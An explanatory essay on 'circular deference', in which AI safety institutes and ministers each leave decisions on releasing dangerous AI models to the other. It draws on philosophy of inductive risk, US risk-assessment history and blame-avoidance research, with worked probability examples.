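# Circular deference between AI researchers and regulators

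## What is circular deference?

Circular deference is a pattern in how governments make decisions about dangerous technology. Technical experts leave a decision to policymakers, the policymakers leave it to the experts, and nobody is accountable for the outcome. It can arise wherever officials depend on specialists, including in food safety, earthquake warnings and artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose a government institute tests a new AI model and finds that it can help a person of modest skill break into company networks. The institute's director publishes the finding and adds that the institute does not decide which models go on sale. A member of parliament asks the minister what she will do, and she replies that the government will act when the science is clear. Each statement is reasonable on its own, because the director has no legal power over sales and the minister has no laboratory.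 Months later the model is still on sale, though nobody in government has ruled that the risk is acceptable. If an attacker uses it to steal a company's data, no official has a duty to explain why the model was available.

### Two questions in one decision

The minister's decision depends on two questions, one about facts and one about values. The factual question is how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Here, that means how many extra break-ins the model will cause and how much damage they will do. The value question is how much risk is acceptable, to whom, and in exchange for what. It includes whether the gains to the model's users justify break-ins at firms that may never use it. Acceptable risk, which some writers call risk tolerance, is the level of risk a decision-maker is prepared to permit.

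More testing helps only with the factual question. Even if the institute could show that the model would cause exactly forty extra break-ins a year, the minister would still have to decide whether forty is too many. When she promises to act once the science is clear, she speaks as if testing could make that decision for her. The sociologist Max Weber made the same distinction a century ago. As Galantino (2022) summarises him in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, science can show a politician which other values a goal would sacrifice, but it cannot relieve the politician of the choice.

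Lynn (1986) traces the regulators' version of this distinction to William Lowrance, who divided work on risk into two phases. In risk assessment, scientists estimate the health effects of different doses of a substance. In risk management, people who need not be scientists weigh those effects against ethical, economic and other social considerations. In *Risk in a Free Society* (1984), a speech he gave as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus explained why an agency might want to keep the phases apart. Many American statutes force an agency to act once scientists find a risk, so an official who fears the consequences of acting may ask for a "reinterpretation" of the data and hide a value judgement in the science. He also admitted that the EPA had found the phases hard to separate, and scholars still dispute whether they can be separated.

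Experts may also answer the value question if someone assigns it to them. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts the ways of answering it into three types: professional judgement, in which technical experts devise the solution; "bootstrapping", a search for guidance in historical precedents; and formal analysis, which uses a theory to calculate the best decision. When a parliament openly hands a decision to a panel of engineers, it is at least clear who is responsible for that decision.

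To defer is to adopt another person's judgement in place of one's own. Lawyers have long used the word this way. Ballotpedia's *Arguments in favor of judicial deference* describes a US federal court as deferring when it yields to an agency's interpretation of a statute or regulation. The concept is loose even in law. Dotan (2019), in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, complains that scholars have written endlessly about one American doctrine of deference and hardly at all about what deference is. Still, a court that defers also issues a ruling, and the losing party knows whose reading of the law prevailed. Deference becomes circular when each side defers to the other, because then neither has a judgement for the other to adopt.

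### The models and the institutions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer medical questions or help attack a network, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a model a simulated company network to attack and count how often it breaks in. The count is evidence on the factual question but doesn't settle it, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

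An advisory body is a group of experts that advises a government but has no power to decide. A regulator has the legal power to grant or refuse permission, carry out inspections, and impose penalties.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It usually has no regulatory power, and the British government said this of its own institute when founding it. An institute is therefore closer to an advisory body than to a regulator, though it runs its own experiments. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a ministerial session in which an official named Beaumont described his institute's work as testing before and after release, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluations.

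The experts may work outside government. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on research priorities, lists people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside staff of the Korea AI Safety Institute. Some of the people best placed to answer the factual question therefore work for companies that sell the models.

### The three-part test

A case counts as circular deference when it meets three conditions:

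1. The decision needs answers to both the factual question and the value question.
2. Each side is on record as waiting for, or following, the other.
3. The outcome is a default decision, or one for which nobody has to give reasons.

Deference is circular only if each group refers the question to the other, so many cases of deference don't count. For example, whether a bridge can carry a load that the law already specifies is a question for engineers, and a minister who leaves it to them isn't avoiding a decision.

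The condition about the record requires evidence from both sides, in a report, a speech or testimony. In AI, evidence from the researchers' side is easy to find. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page *International AI safety report 2026*, notes that independent experts wrote the report to inform policymakers and that it makes no specific policy recommendations. This restraint is normal for scientific advice, and would be part of circular deference only if the policymakers who received the report had also said on record that they were waiting for its writers or merely following them.

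A default decision is the outcome when nobody with a duty to decide does so. It depends on the law. A product stays on sale if companies may sell it until someone stops them, but it stays off the market if they need a licence first. Circular deference can therefore also keep useful products off the market.

The last condition also covers outcomes that somebody chose, if nobody has to give reasons for them. Galantino separates two parts of responsibility: attributability, which means that an observer can trace an outcome to a person who caused it, and accountability, which means that a person has to answer for it. The test concerns accountability. A historian might establish ten years later which official left a file in a drawer, and the case would still qualify if no parliament, court or statute could have made that official explain.

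### Four outcomes that look similar

Small changes to the invented case produce outcomes that resemble circular deference and fail the test.

| Outcome | Example | Why it fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound division of labour | The institute reports the risk; the minister lets sales continue and publishes her reasons. | The minister decides and answers for it. |
| One-sided deference | The minister bans the model and says she only did what the institute advised. | The institute is not waiting for her; its advice becomes the decision. |
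| Ordinary delay under uncertainty | The minister puts off her ruling until a named test ends in June and promises to rule then. | She waits for evidence, keeps the decision and answers for the delay. |
| Decision by someone who is not accountable | The law leaves releases to companies, and a chief executive approves this one without having to explain it. | Neither the institute nor the minister is waiting for the other; the executive decides. |

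A sound division of labour can look like abdication from outside. In a speech, Ruckelshaus described a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, that employed about 600 people and emitted arsenic, which causes cancer. The best available technology did not reduce the risk to a level the public might accept, and it seemed that only closing the plant would. The EPA held three workshops to explain the facts to residents. Some people inferred that Ruckelshaus was giving up his responsibility, or that Tacoma would vote on whether it wanted jobs or health. He replied that the decision, which he had not yet made, was entirely his, and that he wanted to hear the residents but "was not committed to heed" them.

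Politicians' statements during the Covid pandemic offer a possible example of one-sided deference. *Just following the science* (Policy & Politics, 2023) searched national newspapers in Australia, Canada and the UK for leaders' claims that science had led their choices. Leaders often said they were following their chief medical officers, and some politicians and critics presented those officers as the people who decided. Policy never rests on scientific evidence alone, so the claim can hide a choice that the politician made. It also conflicts with the convention of ministerial responsibility, which requires elected politicians to decide and to answer to the electorate, as The Conversation's *The illusion and implications of 'just following the science' COVID-19 messaging* explains for Canada. If the medical officers had also publicly left the choice to the politicians, there would be deference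 on both sides, and whether this was circular deference would depend on whether anybody had to give reasons.

Ordinary delay is probably the hardest of the four to distinguish from circular deference, because the uncertainty is often real. Ruckelshaus cited a National Academy of Sciences estimate that daily exposure to 120 milligrams of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, would cause between 0.22 and 1,144,000 cases of bladder cancer over 70 years. An official facing that range has good reason to want more research. Unlike the minister in the invented case, she can say which evidence she is waiting for, when she expects it and who will then decide. If that date passes without a ruling or a reason, the delay may no longer be ordinary.

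An unaccountable decision can also occur together with circular deference. In the invented case, the developer chooses every day to keep selling its model. That choice does not excuse the director and the minister, who have each told the public that the other is responsible for the ruling.

### Two older ideas: many hands and organised irresponsibility

"Circular deference" is a description and not an established technical term. Two better-known ideas cover neighbouring ground.

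The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected two usual responses, which place responsibility on the hierarchy or on the group, and argued for judging individuals. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

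Those criteria can be applied to what the two officials in the invented case said. The minister's wait for clear science is a plea of ignorance. Thompson holds that ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so it matters whether the minister asked for the tests that would have informed her. The director's statement that the institute does not decide is closer to "I had no choice". Thompson argues that officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose their range of options, and that they remain responsible for what they did within it. The director could not ban the model, but she could have publicly asked the minister for a ruling by a certain date.

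Either official might add that speaking up would have changed nothing, because the other would still not have acted. Thompson discusses a similar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". He points out that if we accept it from one person, the others can use it in turn until no one is responsible. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. The failure to rule on a particular model between March and September, for example, has far fewer causes than a rise in cyberattacks.

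Circular deference differs from Thompson's problem of many hands, which grows with the number of contributors and can arise when all of them act and none defers. A circle needs only two parties, and they are easy to identify. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which a combination of people's actions leads to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which at least some of those responsible are responsible for different features of the outcome. On Thompson's criteria, the invented case is more likely one of fragmented responsibility, though it looks like a void to the injured company. The director would be answerable in principle for making a finding without asking anyone to act, and the minister for not ruling, but nobody in the case has a duty to say so publicly.

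Thompson proposes creating that duty in advance. Individual faults, even added together, may not account for all the harm an organisation does, so he wants specific overseers to watch for structural defects and correct them or recommend changes, so that people know whom to blame next time. The overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, and he concedes that these requirements are in tension because insiders supply much of the knowledge.

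The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used "organised irresponsibility" as the subtitle of *Gegengifte* (1988). Galantino finds the phrase earlier, in the work of the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who wrote in 1951 of a system of power so impersonal that people could no longer see who held it. Beck applied the phrase to technological hazards. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), he argued that science, business and politics produce such hazards together, while responsibility for them is spread across all three. Each institution has its recognised area of competence, and none has to answer for the whole. He called this "responsibility as impunity".

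Beck shows that circular deference can arise without anyone behaving badly. The director who stays within her mandate and the minister who respects scientific advice may both be doing their jobs as written, and if so, replacing them would change little. Beck also includes business, which an account of experts and ministers can easily leave out.

Beck's concept of organised irresponsibility is much wider than circular deference, though. He included global financial markets, arguing that no participant is powerful enough to redirect the flow of money and nobody controls the risk. Traders in these markets are not waiting for a scientist's finding or a minister's ruling, so the case would fail the second condition of the three-part test.

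## Can scientists report a risk without judging how much is acceptable?

Ruckelshaus wanted the EPA to keep risk assessment separate from risk management, and admitted this was hard. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether it is possible. If scientists cannot state a finding without judging which mistakes are tolerable, then the director in the invented case has already answered part of the value question, even though she says release decisions are not hers to make.

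The case for that conclusion rests on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and the harm that follows. The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the argument in 1953. Jeffrey (1956) quotes it in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* to attack it.

### Rudner's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
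2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore decides that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Following Rudner, Jeffrey illustrates the fourth step with two factory inspections, one of polio vaccine and one of ball bearings for roller skates. A sample from each batch passes, and the evidence makes the two batches equally likely to be good. An inspector might still accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, but only because a mistake about the vaccine would be so much worse.

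The same step can be made exact for an AI model. Suppose that a model is either dangerous or safe. Delaying a safe model costs D, releasing a dangerous one costs H, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has an expected cost of pH and delay has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Delay is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which means when

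p > D / (D + H).

With D = 1, the cut-off is 1% if H = 99 and 10% if H = 9. Testing alone cannot determine the ratio of H to D, because the ratio depends partly on the value question.

Suppose that 5% of models like this one are dangerous, and that an institute has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and the test misses 10 of them. The other 950 are safe, and the test clears 855 of them. A model that passes the test therefore has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous (10 out of 865).

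The risk that remains after a clean result is too high under the first cut-off, so this test could never justify a release under that cut-off. Under the second, the risk is acceptable. If the institute sums up the clean result as "no concern", it has judged how much risk is acceptable, and readers can't tell which cut-off it used.

### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

The institute could simply publish the 1.2%. This was Jeffrey's answer to Rudner. He rejected the first step of Rudner's argument and held that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others act on them.

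His main reason was that a finding has many users. A batch of vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that it contains no live virus is the same in either case. A physician needs more confidence in it than a veterinarian does. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for both of them, at least one may get the wrong answer. Adopting the most demanding user's standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone else. The scientist can instead give both a single probability, which each can combine with their own view of what is at stake.

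Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 1.2% is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 1.2%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

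The objection matters in this example because the 1.2% depends on the assumption that 5% of such models are dangerous, and for a new technology nobody may know that figure well. If the true figure is 4%, a clean result leaves a risk of about 0.9%, which passes the stricter cut-off. The institute cannot publish its number without choosing a starting figure, or at least a range.

Scientists may also have no defensible probability to report. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that, in many cases, nobody could justify assigning any probability to a hypothesis. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed minimax, a rule that needs no such probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of delay is a loss of 1 and the worst outcome of release is a loss of 99 or 9, so the rule favours delay either way. Jeffrey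 thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy, though sometimes right, and observed that we lack an account of when to use it. An official without a probability therefore still has to decide how cautious to be, and she cannot use statistics to make that decision.

Philosophers still disagree about Jeffrey's reply. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. She thinks these scientists must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey using more recent theories of rational belief. *Inductive risk* (2022) takes a position between them. It imagines a perfect scientist who reasons by the rules of probability, and concludes that she need not make value judgements of the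 kind that would undermine value-free science, but that in some cases she should.

### Choices made before the final report

Scientists also make choices long before they have a probability to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to these choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examines research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. She finds inductive risk in the choice of method, the classification of data and the interpretation of results.

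One choice of method is the level of statistical significance, which sets how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals must be before researchers treat it as real. A strict level produces fewer false positives (finding an effect that isn't there) and more false negatives (missing one that is). In dioxin research, false positives tend to lead to too much regulation, which costs industry money, and false negatives to too little, which harms public health. Only a better experiment can reduce both kinds of error at once, and such experiments are expensive. A two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

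Testers of AI models face the same trade-off when they decide how suspicious a result must be before they flag it. Suppose the institute in the example could make its test more sensitive, so that it caught 96% of dangerous models but flagged 30% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models if officials delay every flagged model and release the rest.

| Setting of the test | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed | Total cost if H = 99 | Total cost if H = 9 |
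|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 10 | 95 | 1,085 | 185 |
| Catches 96%, wrongly flags 30% | 2 | 285 | 483 | 303 |

The sensitive setting is better if H is 99, but the original is better if H is 9. The testers therefore need some view of the value question to choose the best setting. In practice they may never think about it. Douglas notes that researchers usually take their significance level from their field's tradition or a software package.

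Douglas's example of classifying data comes from a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which became central to how regulators set limits for dioxins. The researchers dosed female rats with dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers. A pathologist re-read the slides for the EPA in 1980, and a panel of seven re-read them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Douglas tabulates how many rats had liver tumours according to each reading.

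| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978 | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose of dioxin, the EPA's reader found three times as many rats with tumours as the paper industry's panel did. The panel could not agree on how to classify the growths, so it decided by majority vote. After the panel's reading, the state of Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxins.

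The counts don't prove that anyone's values or employer influenced them, and the 1990 panel's newer classification system might alone account for some of the change. All three readings found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in undosed rats, so the dispute was about how dangerous dioxin is, not whether it harmed the rats. Douglas needs to show only that competent experts had to make judgement calls on borderline cases, and that habitually calling them one way or the other had foreseeable effects on regulation. The slides support both points. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because other liver damage revealed which rats had received the higher doses.

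How toxicologists interpreted the results mattered even more. Some assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. Others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. A study with 50 rats in each group cannot settle the question, because it would not detect one extra case of cancer per hundred rats. Yet regulators have to worry about effects of that size when millions of people are exposed. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set acceptable levels of dioxins about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the US.

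These choices are a problem for Jeffrey's view. A minister who receives one probability can apply her own cut-off to it, but she never sees the borderline slides, so she cannot weigh the errors that the pathologists chose to risk. Douglas concludes that the scientists have to weigh them, because nobody else can.

She argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it. She also argues that scientists can ignore the consequences of error when error is extremely unlikely, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside their field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams. Neither exception applies to tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

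### Betz's defence of hedged advice

The German philosopher Gregor Betz thinks that scientists can avoid most of these judgments. His paper *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues on political grounds that they should, because in a democracy legitimate institutions should set collective goals, rather than a handful of experts through their findings.

Betz denies that scientific advisers must give plain answers under uncertainty. He grants that a scientist who had to give one would have to choose which risk of error to run, and that neither logic nor evidence settles the choice. But advisers can report a range instead of a single number, run the analysis with each rival model, and vary the significance level to see what changes. If they know very little, they can say which outcomes are possible and which they can rule out. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers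 this, and adds that it is up to elected decision-makers to decide how much risk to run.

His real example is the 2010 guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. They range from hardly understanding a process, in which case scientists might report just that, to being able to give a full probability distribution. Authors are supposed to claim only as much as their state of knowledge supports.

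Douglas had answered this kind of proposal in a 2009 book that Betz quotes. She argued that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that a scientist who treats that second uncertainty as unimportant is making a moral judgement. The AI example supports her, because the cut-off determines whether an error in the estimated share of dangerous models matters. With the 1% cut-off, a clean result justifies release only if fewer than about 4.3% of such models are dangerous to begin with, so release is justified if the share is 4% but not if it is 5%. With the 10% cut-off, a clean result justifies release unless more than a third are dangerous, so release is justified at either figure.

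Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic", which decision-makers rightly take for granted. He is probably right that such a statement is nearly always available. One example would be "We cannot rule out that this model is dangerous", but that is true of almost every capable model, so it doesn't help a minister tell them apart. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) raise a related objection to another defender of value-free risk assessment, arguing that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. A reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, disputes his main example and argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims and so does not escape the problem.

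Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or means to identify every uncertainty and trace its effects, but he regards this as a practical obstacle to an ideal that is still worth approaching. For a testing institute with a few weeks before a release, that obstacle may be most of the problem.

Most of Rudner's argument holds. Evidence is never complete, and how much is enough depends on how serious an error would be. His first step, that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses, fails for the final report, where they can give a probability or a range, but it holds for much of the earlier work. Somebody has to decide whether a slide shows a tumour or whether a partial break-in counts as a success, and few teams can report their doubts about every such decision. Rudner's conclusion that scientists make value judgments is therefore true of most findings that governments use, though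 for practical rather than logical reasons.

Despite their dispute, Betz and Douglas also give scientists similar advice. Betz recommends conditional findings, such as "if we accept this rate of error, we find that...", and points out that Douglas favours stating value assumptions in the same way. A reader who rejects the assumption can then see that the finding does not hold for them.

### How American institutions tried to divide the work

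Officials and scientists in the United States were working on the same problem from the practical side. In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the name "trans-scientific" to questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

His first example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. Checking this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could calculate it at around one in ten million per reactor per year, but they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail, and it was impractical to test the figure by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

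Weinberg wanted different procedures for different kinds of questions, and illustrated this with a proposed supersonic airliner. Scientists could settle among themselves whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The question of how the aircraft's exhaust would affect the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and he thought a formal hearing might help, with opposing experts arguing before a body with the power to rule. Whether to build the aircraft was a question of values, to be decided through politics. The scientist's special duty was "to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins", and he complained that scientists were reluctant to do this. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side had been willing to say that the question could not be resolved.

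A letter to the journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. A minister who delays a decision to wait for an answer that science cannot give yet may be acting sensibly. But if the answer would take 8 billion mice, it will never come, and advisers who know this ought to tell her.

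Congress later asked for a study of whether the government should take risk assessment away from the agencies that regulate. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, relate the dose to the effect, estimate how many people are exposed and how much, and describe the resulting risk and its uncertainties. It treated risk management, the choice of what to do, as a separate task.

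The committee recognized that assessing risk involves policy. Often the data are insufficient and assessors have to choose an assumption, such as whether a harmless dose exists. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy". It recommended that agencies explain them in writing, submit major assessments to independent scientific review, and follow uniform guidelines that set the usual assumptions. An agency would then choose those assumptions before it knew which company or product they would hurt.

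It advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. It argued that the main problem was a shortage of knowledge, which moving staff would not fix, and that a separate body would respond less well to what regulators needed and when. It recommended clearly distinguishing the two tasks conceptually while the people doing them kept talking to each other.

The scheme was influential. D. Warner North, who had served on the committee, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the Red Book's description of the elements of assessment and management was perhaps its most widely reproduced part. The EPA says in its own history of risk assessment that it built the report's principles into its practice. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still treated the Red Book as the model for current practice.

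A later National Research Council committee revised this division in *Understanding Risk* (1996). In the Red Book's scheme, scientists describe the risk at the end of the assessment, in a summary for decision-makers. The later committee thought this was too late to bring in the concerns of decision-makers and the public. An assessment can be technically sound and still answer the wrong question, because values also enter in choosing which harms to study and whom to count. An AI institute that measures attacks on company networks but not fraud against individuals has made such a choice before running any tests.

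The committee therefore recommended starting from the decision that the assessment is meant to inform. Officials, scientists and the people affected should discuss what to analyse at the beginning, and again as results come in. This corrects a weakness in the earlier scheme, but it also gives more people influence over the finding, so it becomes more important to settle in advance who will make the final decision.

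### What experts have to state

A government can still give the factual question to one body and the value question to another, but the first body must state the value choices built into its findings. Otherwise the second may adopt those choices without knowing it.

In the invented case, suppose the director reports "no concern" and adds that her institute does not decide on releases, while the minister says she is following the institute. Each has deferred to the other, but whoever chose the words "no concern" still made a value judgement, and it has reached the public. Neither will defend that judgement, because neither believes she made it.

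The director could instead report that the model has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, that this assumes a starting figure of 5%, and that her staff did not count partial break-ins as successes. She could also work backwards from the cut-off formula to report that, at 1.2%, delay is right for anyone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is at least 86 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This leaves the value question open, in a form that the minister can answer. The minister may think 86 is too high or too low, or reject the terms of the comparison, but she can no longer claim to be waiting for scientists to settle the question.

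## Why would each side hand the question back?

To end their deadlock, the director need only report a 1.2% chance that the model is dangerous, and the minister need only reply with the highest chance she would accept. The minister keeps quiet mostly to avoid blame, while the director does so partly on principle and partly out of self-interest.

### Why politicians avoid the decision

Political scientists call the minister's motive blame avoidance. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. He listed strategies for avoiding blame, including keeping a question off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and "passing the buck".

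A ruling on a dangerous technology fits his account well. If the minister blocks a model, its developer and would-be users lose something immediately and know that she is responsible. If she permits it and an attack follows, the victims also know whom to blame. She can expect less gratitude for a good decision, because nobody can identify an attack that it prevented.

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational strategies are attempts to change how the public sees an event, agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else, and policy strategies rely on rules or procedures that leave an official little to answer for. A minister uses an agency strategy when she refers a decision to an expert panel, and a presentational one when she says she is "following the science".

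Voters may be more forgiving than politicians think. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, points to findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare, long a standard example of a politically dangerous policy. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in experiments that executives facing a crisis did better by accepting responsibility than by deflecting blame, because citizens then thought more highly of their leadership. But a politician who overestimates the punishment will still pass the decision on.

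### The science charade

Officials who cannot avoid a policy decision can still present it as a scientific one. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) describes how American agencies exaggerate the role of science in setting limits on toxic substances to avoid answering for the policy choices involved. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003) called Wagner's paper one of the past decade's most significant law review articles on environmental regulation, though he was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group.

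Her best-documented example is the limit for ozone, a main ingredient of smog. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". In the late 1970s the agency reviewed its ozone limit, then 0.08 parts per million (ppm). Its scientists could not agree on a new figure, and the evidence was so thin that they could have justified anything from 0.08 to 0.25 ppm.

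Douglas Costle, the head of the EPA, faced pressure both to loosen the existing limit and to keep it. White House staff worried about the economy, and a government council on wages and prices produced data suggesting that, at about 0.16 ppm, the costs of further cuts rose and the benefits dropped sharply. David Hawkins, an assistant administrator who had come from an environmental group, insisted that the evidence did not justify loosening the limit. The EPA proposed 0.10 ppm in 1978 and settled on 0.12 ppm less than seven months later.

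The EPA had a reason to choose 0.12 ppm, since it had concluded that health risks were detectable at 0.15 ppm and the lower limit left a margin below that. Wagner adds that the choice may also have been tactical, because several large cities had ozone levels between 0.12 and 0.15 ppm and the new limit let the agency keep pressing their states for improvements. But no experiment could show that the right margin was 0.03 ppm rather than 0.05 or 0.07. In a 1981 interview, Costle said that any number would have been a political loser and called his choice "a value judgment".

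The EPA's published explanation gave a different impression. The agency offered fifteen pages of scientific justification and conceded only at the end that no set of facts pointed to an undisputed figure. Even there, it said that the administrator was exercising "informed scientific judgment". It covered the economic effects in four sentences. Industry and environmental groups both sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the limit because the EPA had considered the relevant studies rationally.

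The EPA had a legal reason to write the explanation this way. It read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider costs when setting such limits, and the same court confirmed that reading in 1980. If the agency had described Costle's meetings with the White House frankly, it might have lost its case.

The ozone limit fails the three-part test for circular deference. Costle made a decision, and his agency had to defend it in court. The scientists had failed to agree on a number, which is different from leaving the choice to him. However, the case shows how the policymaker's half of circular deference can begin. Costle told the public that science had guided his decision, and the judges then reviewed it as a scientific judgement, although it had been a compromise.

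Wagner thinks officials who do this are behaving rationally, given what they face:

- Judges tend to defer to an agency on matters at the "frontiers of scientific inquiry", but sometimes overturn policy choices that it states openly.
- Agencies must answer public comments on a proposed rule, and few members of the public can comment on a highly technical one.
- Congress and the White House find it harder to second-guess a number that comes from scientists. Costle said that getting one from them would "lend more credibility to the decision".

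Legislators often contribute to the problem by giving agencies vague instructions, such as to prevent "unreasonable risk". These instructions pass the value question from Congress to the agency before any scientist sees it. Legislators can later attack the agency for weak enforcement.

An agency can also use science to defend doing nothing. In 1982 the EPA declined to regulate formaldehyde, which causes cancer in rats, saying the data did not show a significant risk to people. The official responsible, John Todhunter, said that assessing the risk was a scientific matter, not a legal one. Critics, including the head of the agency's own advisory committee on cancer risk, said he had tailored the science to fit the decision. Two years later, under Ruckelshaus, the EPA reversed its position based on the same evidence.

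Waiting for science can delay regulation even when everyone is sincere. Wagner calculates that by 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the standards they needed under laws that based limits on scientific findings about health. Where they could base limits on the best available technology, they issued about three times as many in the same period. Technology-based limits may be easier to write for other reasons, but the difference is what one would expect if agencies were waiting for answers that scientists could not give.

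Her evidence is also limited. She relies on other scholars' case studies, mostly of the EPA in the 1970s and 1980s, and motives are hard to prove. For ozone she had Costle's admission, but in many other cases she infers a hidden policy choice because the science left a gap and the agency did not say how it had filled it.

### Why experts hold back

Many scientists are trained not to go beyond their evidence. Wagner describes a cautious scientist whose agency has asked her to set a limit. She won't impose her own values on a rule with large economic effects, so she keeps looking for data while her superiors wait for her result. If the question is what Weinberg called trans-scientific, she will never find enough data.

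Some experts also believe that unelected people should not set values for everyone else. The National Research Council committee that wrote the 1994 report on risk assessment split over this. Some members wanted to advise the EPA on which assumptions to use where evidence was lacking, arguing that experts should give their views. The majority worried that experts' biases might not match the public's values and declined to recommend any.

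Leaving the choice to the EPA had a drawback, because the agency presented its choices as science. The same report criticized the EPA for never explaining the policy basis for the main assumptions in its cancer guidelines. This comes closer to circular deference than the ozone case does, because both sides were on record. It still isn't a clear example, since the EPA had written down its assumptions, and companies and campaigners could challenge the rules that depended on them.

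Restraint can also serve the experts' interests. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name "boundary-work" to scientists' efforts to distinguish their work from non-science. Wagner draws on his argument that scientists place the boundary where it helps them gain authority and resources or keep governments out. One of Gieryn's examples is a National Academy of Sciences panel on secrecy and national security, which treated new technology as a product of science when justifying public funding but excluded it from science when defending scientists against regulation.

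A testing institute can draw a boundary in the same way, by describing its tests as science and the release of a model as policy. It then keeps control of the tests and stays out of the argument about the release. The distinction may be both correct and convenient, as it is for the director in the invented case.

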